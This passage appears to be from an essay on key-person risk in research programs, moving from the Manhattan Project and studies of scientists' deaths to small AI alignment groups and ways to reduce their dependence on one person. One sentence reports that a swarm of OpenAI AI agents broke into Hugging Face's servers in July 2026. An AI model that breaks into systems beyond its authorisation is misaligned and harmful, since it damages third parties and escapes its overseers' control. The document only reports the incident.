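new duration = old duration ÷ (1 − fall in the rate of work)

About 35 months passed between Groves's appointment and Hiroshima. If the project had worked 5 percent more slowly, it would have taken about 37 months (35 ÷ 0.95), and if it had worked 8 percent more slowly, about 38 (35 ÷ 0.92). That delay of two to three months is within the estimated delay of one to five months from replacing Groves.

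The two effects match in size only by coincidence, since biologists' papers have little in common with uranium factories. But an effect of that size can look negligible in an economics journal and decisive in a history of the war, because less than three months separated the bombing of Hiroshima from the planned invasion of Japan.

The parts of a big program also depend on one another more than the papers in a field do. A biologist's colleagues can still publish their papers if she never writes her next one, but the fuel for a bomb is useless if nobody finishes the design. A subfield can also recover from a loss even if outsiders take five years to make up for it, but the whole Manhattan Project took less time than that.

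### Averages and rare cases

In a hypothetical group of twenty programs, eighteen directors make no difference to the schedule, one saves three years and one wastes three. The average effect is zero, so a study that reports only the average will miss the effects of both directors. A biographer will choose the director who saved three years and will correctly credit her with saving them.

Both accounts are accurate, but a funder can't use either to work out the odds that the next director will be the good exception rather than the bad one. To estimate those odds, researchers have to measure how widely the effects vary, as Jones and Olken did for national leaders. The studies of coauthors mostly report averages. Azoulay and colleagues did check that their result didn't depend on a few stars with very many coauthors. Still, the people who get biographies are those whose influence is one in a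 thousand, and a sample of 112 deaths will usually include none of them.

### Where the death studies stop applying

The third premise, that other people are no harder to replace than these stars, goes well beyond what the economists claim. In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues warned readers not to apply their results to fields where scientists collaborate differently. Their examples were pure mathematics, where teams are very small, and high-energy particle physics, where equipment costs so much that a single team or a few large ones can make up the entire field.

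They expect succession to work differently in such fields. Where research needs expensive, specialized equipment, the rules for using it will probably favor insiders. Newcomers may find it easier to enter fields where scientists work alone or in very small groups. It is also unclear whether the results hold in industry, where the market influences which problems researchers pursue.

The closest thing to big science in their data is the large clinical trial, which needs a substantial organization to collect and monitor results. About a tenth of the subfields relied heavily on such trials. The changes after a star's death were about as large in those subfields as in the rest, although the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

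Even a large trial is very different from the Manhattan Project. When a star biologist died, outsiders could read the star's papers and start work on the same problems. No outsider could have done this with plutonium production in 1943, because the work was secret and required a reactor that only the government could pay for. We also can't learn much from these deaths about people who control the money and staff of a whole program.

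### When one person matters more

A person has a large effect on a program if their decisions control much of the result and a replacement would have decided differently or done the work less well.

Leaders with little freedom to decide cannot have much effect, however able they are. In *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, Byman and Pollack propose that individuals have more influence on foreign policy when power is concentrated in their hands, when the pressures on them conflict or when circumstances are changing quickly. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, Britain's Foreign Office advised Margaret Thatcher not to send a task force. Defense officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the treasury worried about the cost. Thatcher sent the task force anyway, and Byman and Pollack think that Britain might well have negotiated under another prime minister.

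They admit that they drew several of their ideas from a biased selection of cases, mostly wars. The point about concentrated power has better support, because Jones and Olken found a contrast between autocrats and democratic leaders.

Urgency does not always give a leader more influence. Good Authority points out that leaders are interchangeable in routine business, and also in emergencies where only one response makes sense. Research directors probably have the most influence when several approaches look reasonable and nobody knows which will work. Groves inherited the plan to skip the pilot plants, but he chose the head of Los Alamos from several plausible candidates, picking the least obvious one.

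The number of qualified candidates matters too. Suppose their abilities follow a bell curve and the organization always appoints the best. The replacement is then the second best, and the average gap between the two is:

| Qualified candidates | Gap between best and second best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.36 |

Going from two candidates to ten halves the gap, but going from ten to a hundred reduces it by only another third. An organization therefore gets much of the benefit from having just a few people who could do the job. If there is only one candidate, the job may not get done without that person.

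People also matter more early on, when they make choices that are hard to reverse later, as Rickover did with the Navy's reactors and Korolev's engineers did with the N1's tests. This suggests that a program would have turned out very differently if it had never had its founder. It is less clear that losing a founder early does more harm than losing one later, since American start-ups that lost a founder shrank by about as much whether they were young or older.

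Losing someone is especially damaging when much of what that person knows is unwritten. According to Azoulay and colleagues, scientific techniques often remain partly unwritten long after their discovery, and researchers pass them on within close teams. Even an equally able replacement needs someone to learn from, which would have been a problem if Nichols had suddenly had to take over from Groves.

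### Leaders from outside the usual channels

Careful screening, such as years of promotions, makes candidates more alike, so it matters less which one gets the job. Mukunda built his *leader filtration theory* on this idea in his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*. Sometimes a person reaches the top without this screening and may be very different from any likely alternative. Such a leader can have a very large effect, for good or ill, if constraints inside and outside the organization are weak enough.

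The gaps in the table above are in standard deviations, and careful promotion reduces the standard deviation of ability among the candidates. If it halves the standard deviation, it also halves the gap between the leader and the next in line.

Another chapter of *Indispensable*, *Enter the Presidents*, sets out two predictions. Unfiltered leaders should tend to have a high impact, and their performance should vary more than that of filtered leaders. Mukunda tested the theory on 40 American presidents and classed 19 of them as unfiltered, according to NPR's *Decision Time* (2012). Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, report how many of these were in the top and bottom ten of his ranking, which leaves four for the middle:

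| Place in the ranking | Presidents | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 7 |
| Middle | 20 | 4 |
| Bottom | 10 | 8 |

If filtration had nothing to do with rank, at least 15 of the 19 unfiltered presidents would fall in the top or bottom group only about once in 1,600 tries. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but there are other reasons to doubt it.

One reason is the way Mukunda classified the presidents. According to Whitford and Elkind, the dividing line was eight years in national elective office. That can't be the whole rule, because James Polk, one of the seven unfiltered presidents in the top ten, had spent fourteen years in the House of Representatives. John Tyler and Andrew Johnson, both in the bottom ten, were also classified as unfiltered, though each had spent more than ten years in Congress. Those two became president when their predecessors died, which is a reasonable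 ground for an exception. But whoever makes the exceptions probably has some idea of which presidents were great, and this could influence the decision.

Whitford and Elkind point out that the ranking is also open to dispute. Historians may give extreme ratings to presidents who governed in dramatic times. A crisis could both help an untested candidate win office and give him the chance to succeed or fail on a large scale. Crises would then produce the same pattern even if experience made no difference.

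Mukunda also examined eight leaders from dictatorships, the military, business and scientific research, and found that all eight would count as unfiltered. But he chose people already widely believed to have been highly consequential. A fairer test would include unfiltered leaders whom hardly anyone remembers.

Companies offer a larger sample of leaders who have not passed through their organization's own filter, namely chief executives hired from outside. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is an Outsider CEO a Good Choice?* describes a study of 90 companies in which outsiders did neither better nor worse than insiders on average, but did better at companies that had been performing poorly or whose industry was growing fast. In November 2025 Semafor reported on a Yale study in which outsiders did worse, especially in their first year. These studies compare averages, but the theory predicts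 a difference in the spread of results. Quigley (2019) knew of only one earlier study of how companies choose chief executives that had looked at the spread.

The theory fits some of the big research programs. The military promotes its generals step by step, so Groves should have had close substitutes, and Norris thinks he did. Rickover became an admiral only because politicians overrode the Navy's filter. Oppenheimer, who may have been harder to replace than Groves, had never run a large organization. But Marshall also came through the Army's filter, so even a strict filter can leave large differences between candidates.

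Under this theory, a funder deciding whether to back an unusual person is deciding how much risk to take. Mukunda told NPR that there are "many more ways to fail than there are to succeed", and he thinks that gambling on an unfiltered leader makes sense mostly when things are already going badly. It can also make sense if failure does little harm. Suppose an unknown researcher has a one in ten chance of a result worth 50, which averages out to 5, while an established one reliably produces a result worth 3. A funder with a hundred grants should prefer unknown researchers, but a funder with a single grant would get nothing from the same choice nine times out of ten.

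### The same researcher in two places

Suppose a researcher does as much work as three ordinary colleagues. In one case, she belongs to a subfield of 500 laboratories with five people each, and has 47 coauthors. In the other, she belongs to a group of five that is the only one pursuing its approach, and her only coauthors are the other four. When she leaves, each coauthor's output falls by 5 to 8 percent. The table measures output in ordinary researchers:

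| | Subfield of 500 laboratories | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Output before she leaves | 2,502 | 7 |
| Loss of her own work | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of her coauthors' work | 2.4 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Fall in total output | 0.2 to 0.3% | 46 to 47% |

The subfield loses more work than the group because she had more coauthors there, but it barely slows down. The group loses almost half its output, so a project it would have finished in five years now takes more than nine.

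The estimate for the group is probably too low, because the figure of 5 to 8 percent comes mainly from occasional past coauthors, and these four work with her every day. If only she knows how to do a necessary step, the project stops until one of them learns it.

The subfield is also more likely to recover than an approach that only five people pursue, because hundreds of other laboratories can take up her questions and scientists from other fields may move in. Few outsiders will have heard of the smaller approach, so if the other four people give it up, decades could pass before anyone tries it again, as happened with Yule's random process.

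How much a leader's departure affects the field outside her group depends on the approach she was pursuing. If the approach was never going to work, the field loses little. If it would have worked but another method would reach the same goal a year later, her departure delays the field by only a year, even if it ends the group.

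## Key-person risk in small AI alignment groups

Groups of about five people are common in AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some groups develop mathematical theories of how agents learn and choose, while others test language models for deception or try to understand a model's internal computations.

### How small the groups are

In September 2025, roughly 600 people at nearly 70 organizations worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The median organization had five people, and almost a third had three or fewer. Among the larger organizations, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 50 technical staff and the AI company Anthropic had about 40.

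These estimates come mostly from the organizations' websites and are probably too low, because they leave out many people in universities, companies and Chinese institutes who work on safety but don't belong to a group known for it. The field is also growing fast. The number of full-time researchers had been rising by about 21 percent a year, and leading machine learning conferences now accept over 100 times as many safety papers a year as in 2019.

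Even so, some research agendas, meaning connected sets of questions and methods that a group pursues over several years, depend on one to three people:

| Researcher or group | People in 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | 1 | How the brain's built-in drives work, and what they imply for a brain-like AI |
| CORAL | 2 | A mathematical theory of learning agents |
| Simplex | 2 | How language models represent the world, using methods from physics |
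| Truthful AI | 3 | How training changes a model's honesty and behavior |

Some of these agendas would survive the loss of their leader much better than others. In 2025 Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, and his colleagues showed that a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere soon took up the question, so work on it would continue without him. Far fewer people could take over CORAL's theory, because they would first have to learn its mathematics and then decide it was worth several years of their time.

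Alignment groups get many more applicants than they can hire, so a junior researcher is usually easy to replace. Someone who can set an agenda and supervise others is much harder to find, partly because the large AI companies employ many of the people with that experience.

### Key-person risk and the truck factor

*Key-person risk* is the expected loss to an organization from the death, illness, departure or removal of someone hard to replace. In its simplest form,

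key-person risk = chance of losing the person × loss if it happens

If a group has a 10 percent chance of losing its leader in a given year, and the loss would set it back a year, its expected loss is about 5 weeks of work a year (0.1 × 52 weeks).

Programmers often use a cruder measure, the *truck factor* or *bus factor*. It is the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project, for example if a truck hit them. A group of eight has a truck factor of one if only one member can raise money. The truck factor ignores how likely people are to leave and how long the project would stall, but it is easier to estimate than the expected loss.

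*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, depended on a few people. It identified each file's main authors by who had created it and who had changed it most. A project's core developers were the smallest group who were main authors of at least half its files. Of the projects, 57 percent had only one core developer, 25 percent had two, and fewer than 6 percent had more than five.

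Important projects can be just as exposed. Avelino and colleagues cite OpenSSL, a security library that two-thirds of web servers used. A single developer maintained it until 2014, when the discovery of a serious bug drew attention to this dependence.

A developer counted as gone after a year without contributions. By that standard, 315 of the projects, or 16 percent, had lost all their core developers at least once. Of these, 128 projects, or 41 percent, later gained at least one new core developer. A single newcomer or former minor contributor was usually enough to rescue a project. Almost two-thirds of the rescues came within a year of the loss, and only 2 percent took until the fourth year.

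Less popular projects did much worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects with much looser entry requirements. About 90 percent had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those attracted a new core developer. Some of the others were probably finished or had few users, so their abandonment may not have mattered much. The surviving projects were younger than the other abandoned projects in the first study but older in the second.

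Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 people who had taken over abandoned software projects, and more than half of those who explained why said they were using the software themselves. By analogy, an alignment agenda is more likely to find a new leader if people outside the group already use its methods. That leader may also have less to work from than someone taking over a software project, because anyone can read a program's code, while much of a research agenda may be in unpublished notes or in somebody's head.

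However, many of these programmers were volunteers. New core developers mentioned lack of time more than any other obstacle, and a research group with money can pay somebody to take over. Two of the developers in the survey thought the question hardly applied to their projects because a company supported them.

### Founders who left and institutions that withdrew

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2021. He left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. ARC continued under Jacob Hilton, with about four researchers in 2025, and kept working on Christiano's main question of how to explain mathematically what a neural network is doing.

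ARC had also started a larger project that no longer depended on Christiano. Beth Barnes had built a team there to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR. By 2025 METR had about 31 technical staff.

A very small theoretical group can survive its founder's departure, at least if colleagues who share the founder's approach remain. It is much harder to tell whether ARC has progressed as fast as it would have with Christiano. A theory group may go years between major results under any leader, so a similar gap after he left would not be strong evidence that his departure slowed the work.

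Researchers left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, because the organization changed direction. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, and the previous head, Nate Soares, became president. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The team that studied the mathematical foundations of goal-directed systems left that year.

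MIRI's best-known thinkers, Soares and the founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, stayed. The researchers lost their institution's support because its leaders had changed their minds about what was worth doing. Estimating MIRI's truck factor would not have revealed this danger, because the measure is based on the assumption that a project continues as long as its key people stay.

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, even though its founder, Nick Bostrom, was still in charge. Its parent faculty had not let it hire or raise money since 2020. Its work on AI policy survived because the people responsible for it had already moved it into a separate organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had about 40 staff in 2025.

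The Oxford institute needed a new host to survive, and a new director would not have been enough. Replacing a host can be as hard as replacing a person.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

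OpenAI's Superalignment team collapsed after its leaders left, but it may have lost the company's support first. The team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, an equally able replacement would have had the same trouble. Leike's departure would then be partly a result of the team's problems, and attributing everything that followed to his departure would overstate its effect.

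Leike soon joined Anthropic to lead similar research. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work after Leike left, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for a start-up in early 2025.

The head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, changed in July 2024, and the new head had moved to healthcare work by April 2025. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several others. It published a new version of the team's safety framework that same month, so the work continued. A large company can reassign tasks and people in ways that a nonprofit with four researchers can't.

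In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams at OpenAI. This left the company without a group whose main job was explaining its mission.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It did not say what information was involved.

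Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

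Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without knowing what the three shared. Either way, OpenAI lost people who were valuable partly because of their contacts at other organizations. A new employee could read Balesni's documents in a week but might need months to earn the same trust from researchers at rival companies.

The dismissals may also have affected people who kept their jobs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. If so, some of the loss will come from problems that nobody reports, and that part would be very hard to measure. OpenAI answers that it cannot do its work without a high degree of trust. A company that let employees ignore its rules on confidential information could also find it harder to share such information with outside investigators.

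OpenAI's overall safety effort was already growing when the three left. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company's estimate of time spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and transfers. This growth does not show whether anyone else could do the particular work of those who left.

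### What the field loses when someone changes jobs

When a researcher moves to another alignment group, her old group can lose a great deal while the field loses little:

loss to the field = loss to the old group − gain to the new group

Suppose a researcher adds ten papers a year to her group's output, including three by colleagues who could not have written them without her. She moves to a company, where she adds eight papers a year, again counting colleagues' papers that depend on her. Her old group loses ten papers a year, but the field loses only two. If the company keeps half of the new work secret, researchers elsewhere see six fewer papers a year.

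A researcher's move to another organization could also benefit alignment research, if she has more computing power or better colleagues there. Jan Leike's move to Anthropic may be an example, given his complaints about the support he had at OpenAI.

Sometimes a group recovers from a departure but the field loses the person. In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a small nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch. Epoch carried on, and in September 2026 OpenAI was using its classification of research tasks to analyze the work of OpenAI's own staff. But people who had hoped the three would spend their careers understanding or reducing AI's risks lost more than Epoch's continued output suggests.

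### An estimate for a group with three key people

A hypothetical group has three key people, each with an assumed 15 percent chance of leaving in any year. Some real teams have far higher turnover. When OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, five of the company's technical leaders served on it. Only two of them had the same or similar jobs eleven months later.

Each person has an 85 percent chance of staying for a year. If they decide independently, all three stay for three years only if nine such yearly chances go the group's way:

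chance of at least one departure = 1 − 0.85⁹ ≈ 77 percent

A group like this should therefore expect to lose somebody, but it is much less likely to lose all three people. Each person has a 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39 percent chance of leaving within three years, so the chance that all three leave is 0.39³, or about 6 percent.

People in the same group often leave together, however, because of a dispute, a canceled grant or a new company that hires several of them. The figures from GitHub suggest that this is common. About 20 percent of the projects with one core developer lost that person. If developers left independently, at most 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) of the projects with two or more would lose all of them, but about 12 percent did. The comparison is rough because the size of a project's core team changes over time.

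To include joint departures in the example, suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance of an event that drives out all three people. Each person's other reasons for leaving are a little weaker than before, so that the total risk per person is still 15 percent a year. Suppose also that the group loses 20 percent of its output if one key person leaves, 50 percent if two leave, and everything if all three leave:

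| Key people lost within three years | Output lost | Chance if they leave independently | Chance with joint departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% | 32% |
| One | 20% | 44% | 37% |
| Two | 50% | 27% | 15% |
| Three | 100% | 6% | 16% |
| **Expected loss** | | **28%** | **31%** |

To get the expected loss, we multiply each loss by its chance and add up the results. For independent departures, this gives

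0.44 × 20 + 0.27 × 50 + 0.06 × 100 ≈ 28 percent

With joint departures, the group is more likely to keep everyone, but also almost three times as likely to lose everyone. The expected loss rises only slightly, from 28 to 31 percent. It rises because the last person's departure removes half of the group's output. If each departure removed a third, the expected loss would be the same in both columns, because the average number of people who leave is the same.

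The difference grows once we allow for recovery. Suppose that the people who remain can hire and train replacements, and so win back half of what the group lost. If all three have gone, nobody is left to do this and the group closes. The losses are now 10, 25 and 100 percent:

| | Without recovery | With partial recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Independent departures | 28% | 17% |
| With joint departures | 31% | 24% |

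Recovery removes about 40 percent of the expected loss when people leave independently, but less than a quarter when they sometimes leave together. In the second case, about two-thirds of the remaining expected loss comes from losing all three people. A group that plans only for one resignation at a time would therefore overlook most of its risk.

These estimates of output at the end of three years do not include the work lost while the group looks for replacements or the time senior people spend training them. The percentages for lost output are also guesses, and a group could easily get them wrong. For example, it might discover only after its administrator leaves that nobody else knows when the grant applications are due.

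The estimate also does not separate the group's loss from the field's. If all three people leave together to start a new group with the same agenda, the old group loses everything, but the field may lose only the few months it takes them to set up. If they leave because no one will fund the agenda, the field may lose the agenda altogether.

### Whether AI agents make researchers easier to replace

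AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and carry out other long tasks on a computer, might reduce this risk by doing some of a missing researcher's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, looks at how the company's own researchers use them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents complete a task without human help:

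| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The success rate also varies between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

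Groups often depend on a colleague who knows how to fix the equipment, and agents are already replacing this kind of expert. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* describes teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. If agents can work out how a system behaves from its code and logs, a group loses less when the person who built it leaves.

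In September, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that its coding agent had helped produce important insights for the next version. Astra is one of OpenAI's main models.

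In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. A team that would rather have six people with agents than ten without them must think that agents raise each person's output by at least two-thirds, since 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67. But a manager cutting four people out of ten would presumably keep the one with the best ideas, so the survey answer is much stronger evidence about how replaceable an average team member has become than about the team's leader.

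Agents could even increase a group's dependence on its leader. In the group of five where one researcher does as much as three ordinary colleagues, total output is seven times that of an ordinary member. Without agents, losing an ordinary member reduces the group's output by 14 percent, and losing the star's own work reduces it by 43 percent. If agents could do four-fifths of an ordinary member's work but none of the star's, the first figure would fall to 3 percent and the second would stay at 43. The group might then stop hiring junior researchers, and in a few years it would have nobody who could succeed the star.

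A small nonprofit may also be unable to afford as much agent use as OpenAI. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Many alignment groups couldn't pay a researcher that much, although they could get some of the benefit with far less agent use.

Theoretical groups may gain the most from AI agents, because AI systems can now prove difficult theorems. If one of CORAL's two researchers left, an AI system could do much of the remaining mathematics, but somebody would still have to state the problem and check the results. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical papers on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The harder part for alignment is probably deciding which theorem, if true, would make a real AI system safer. A wrong choice can lead to a correct but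 useless proof, and a proof checker would not catch the mistake.

It is uncertain how long people will keep this advantage. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within the three years of the worked example. If it succeeds, small alignment groups may find it much easier to replace a lost colleague's ideas, but they would still need people that funders and other researchers trust.

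## Ways to make a research group less dependent on one person

Funders and other researchers are slow to trust a newcomer, so a group has to introduce them to someone else before its leader leaves if it wants to keep their trust. Other losses need different preparations. Savings can pay salaries while a group looks for a new leader. If a group has eight people and spends $200,000 a year on each, for example, it would need $1.6 million to cover a year's costs. But savings don't preserve the old leader's plans for what to try next.

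### Deputies and separate executives

If a group's leader is suddenly absent, a deputy can approve spending and answer funders the next day, provided she already has the authority and has practice using it. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had no such deputy until he chose Thomas Farrell near the end of the war.

In 2016 MIRI made Malo Bourgon its chief operating officer and "second-in-command", in charge of its finances, events and daily operations. He became chief executive on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially in June. In MIRI's announcement, his predecessor, Nate Soares, called the change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had been running the organization day to day for years. But having a well-prepared deputy could not protect the MIRI researchers who left in 2024, because the leaders had changed their minds about the research.

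A deputy who spends one day a week on the job costs the group of eight about $40,000 a year, or 2.5 percent of its budget. The leader also has to accept some decisions she would have made differently.

If one person runs both the research and the organization, the group loses its lead researcher and its manager when she leaves. A separate executive can keep grants, hiring and payroll going. The position takes an eighth of the budget in a group of eight and a fifth in a group of five, but it also frees the lead researcher from administration. Splitting the job also raises the chance that the group will lose a leader. If each of the two has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a year, and they decide independently, the chance of losing at least one is 28 percent and the chance of losing both is about 2 percent.

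The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, split its top job in January 2025. Jesse Clifton announced in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he was stepping down as executive director. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. Both had started at the center as summer fellows, and Clifton stayed part-time to help them. Taylor left that August. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Cook remained in charge and another researcher took over the experimental work. The center continued to publish but cut back its work on building a community of researchers, and it blamed the cutback on staff departures.

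### Written notes and a second researcher

Notes on unfinished ideas and failed attempts can preserve some of what a departing researcher knows. A useful entry records what she tried, what happened, why she stopped and what would make the idea worth trying again. Without such notes, a successor could spend six months on an approach that has already failed.

If all eight people spend an hour a week on such notes, that takes a fifth of one person's time, which costs $40,000 a year. Six months of a researcher's time costs $100,000, so the notes pay for themselves if they prevent one such repetition every two and a half years.

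The evidence that publishing a group's work helps others continue it is indirect. Other scientists had to rediscover what Cavendish left unpublished, and strangers have revived many abandoned software projects whose code was public. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote up some of its older internal research for collaborators, but it keeps much of its strategic research private. Private notes can help a successor inside the group, but outsiders can't use them to continue the work if the group closes.

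Someone who has read notes on how to run an experiment may still get it wrong the first few times, so each line of work needs a second person who has done it. If the group has four lines of work and backing up each takes 10 percent of someone's time, the total is 0.4 of a full-time position, or $80,000 a year, plus the teachers' time. The group gets some of this back, because a colleague who understands the work can also find mistakes in it.

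A group should train backups for other members as well as its stars. Choi and colleagues found that a start-up also suffered when it lost an original team member whose earlier pay had been average for the team. The study didn't test whether training a second person would have helped, but the lasting damage from losing early employees suggests that a group should first train backups for the people who have been there longest.

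### A second group on the same agenda

These measures help little if everyone leaves together or the host institution closes the group. The surest protection is a second group elsewhere that works on the same agenda. In the previous section's example with joint departures, a group had a 16 percent chance of losing all three of its key people within three years. If two such groups had unrelated risks, the chance of both losing all their key people in that time would be about 2.6 percent (0.16²). Their risks are related if one funder pays for both, because it could end both with a single decision.

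A second group of eight costs another $1.6 million a year, so whether to start one is a decision for funders. A small group can sometimes get the same protection at almost no cost by publishing work that others want to continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk led work on *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers openly ask a model to behave badly during training so that it is less likely to do so elsewhere. Anthropic worked on the technique at about the same time and did follow-up work, so the research could continue without the center.

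### Reserves and grants that outlast the leader

Financial reserves can keep a group's staff employed if funders wait to see who takes over after the leader leaves. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Many Companies Aren't Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* reports a survey of directors in which companies expected to need 90 days on average to find a permanent chief executive. A research group would probably need longer, because few people could lead its agenda.

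Six months of reserves would be $800,000 for the group of eight. The group spends this money only if something goes wrong, but holding it in reserve delays research it could have paid for. The Center on Long-Term Risk aims for twelve months of reserves.

A funder can provide similar protection by promising to continue a grant for six months after the leader leaves. This costs the group nothing, but the funder risks paying for work that produces no useful results.

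### Insurance and key-person clauses

Businesses can also insure the lives of important employees. OneDigital's *Key Person Life Insurance Can Help Stabilize Businesses* explains that the company pays the premiums, owns the policy and collects the payout if the employee dies. The employee must consent in writing, and coverage for disability may require a separate policy.

Life insurance on a leader is cheap because deaths are rare. An American in her early forties has very roughly a 1 in 500 chance of dying in a given year, so the expected payout on a $1 million policy is about $2,000 a year. But if she has a 15 percent chance of leaving for any reason that year, death accounts for only about one departure in 75. The policy pays nothing if she resigns, and a resignation can also do serious harm. In *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, Wang (2019) found that young British companies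 performed significantly worse after senior managers left. Wang estimated this effect using a regional business policy that changed the managers' opportunities elsewhere.

*Key Human Capital* (Israelsen and Yonker, 2017) used companies' disclosures of key-person insurance to identify those that depended on a few people. The most dependent companies lost 8 percent of their value after announcing that a key employee was leaving. These employees were four times as likely as top managers to have a PhD, which suggests that companies often depend on someone other than the person in charge. The study does not show that insurance reduced the loss.

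Investment funds use *key-person clauses*, which let investors reconsider if the people they trusted leave. The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents investors in private funds, recommends that such a departure automatically suspend new investments, and that the suspension become permanent within 180 days unless a large majority of investors vote to resume. ILPA wants the clause to name the people who will determine the fund's results, whatever their titles. It also wants managers to tell investors if one of these people can no longer give the fund enough time.

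Key person clauses are standard in private equity. According to Preqin's *Remedial actions following key person events in investment funds* (2026), 97 percent of private equity funds suspend new investments after losing a key person, for about 170 days on average.

A key-person clause protects investors' money without making the fund less dependent on the person. A research funder would also need to change the clause before using it. An investment fund can postpone new deals for six months and still own its old ones, but a research group that can't pay salaries for six months will lose its staff. A better clause would stop new hires and projects while the funder continued to pay the existing team, and would set a date for deciding what to do next.

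### Whether planned successions go better

Most of the evidence on succession planning comes from large companies. *Does Lead Time in CEO Succession Matter?* (Rivolta, 2018) compared CEOs' planned retirements with departures due to death or illness between 1999 and 2008. Companies that had time to prepare did better around the handover, and Rivolta estimated that lead time could save a company about $136 million.

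Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, found that only 12.9 percent of changes of chief executive at American public companies followed a previously disclosed plan. Companies that followed one were less likely to appoint an interim chief or lose other executives afterward, and their new chiefs tended to stay longer. However, the economists counted a handover as planned only if the company mentioned its plan when describing the handover. If a company abandoned its plan in a crisis, the handover would have counted as unplanned, which would make plans look more effective than they are.

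Companies that plan may also be healthier to begin with. *The cost of a forced CEO succession*, a 2015 article in FM Magazine, reports that the median shareholder return was −0.5 percent in the year before a planned change and −13 percent in the year before a forced one. Companies that fired their CEOs were already in trouble, so their later problems can't all be due to a lack of planning.

*Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) estimates a model of how boards decide. In the model, a plan reduces the cost of changing chief executives by up to a third and makes the board's first assessment of a successor 25 percent more accurate. Both benefits arise mainly when the successor is an insider. But requiring companies to promote insiders would work less well than requiring only a plan, because the best candidate is sometimes an outsider.

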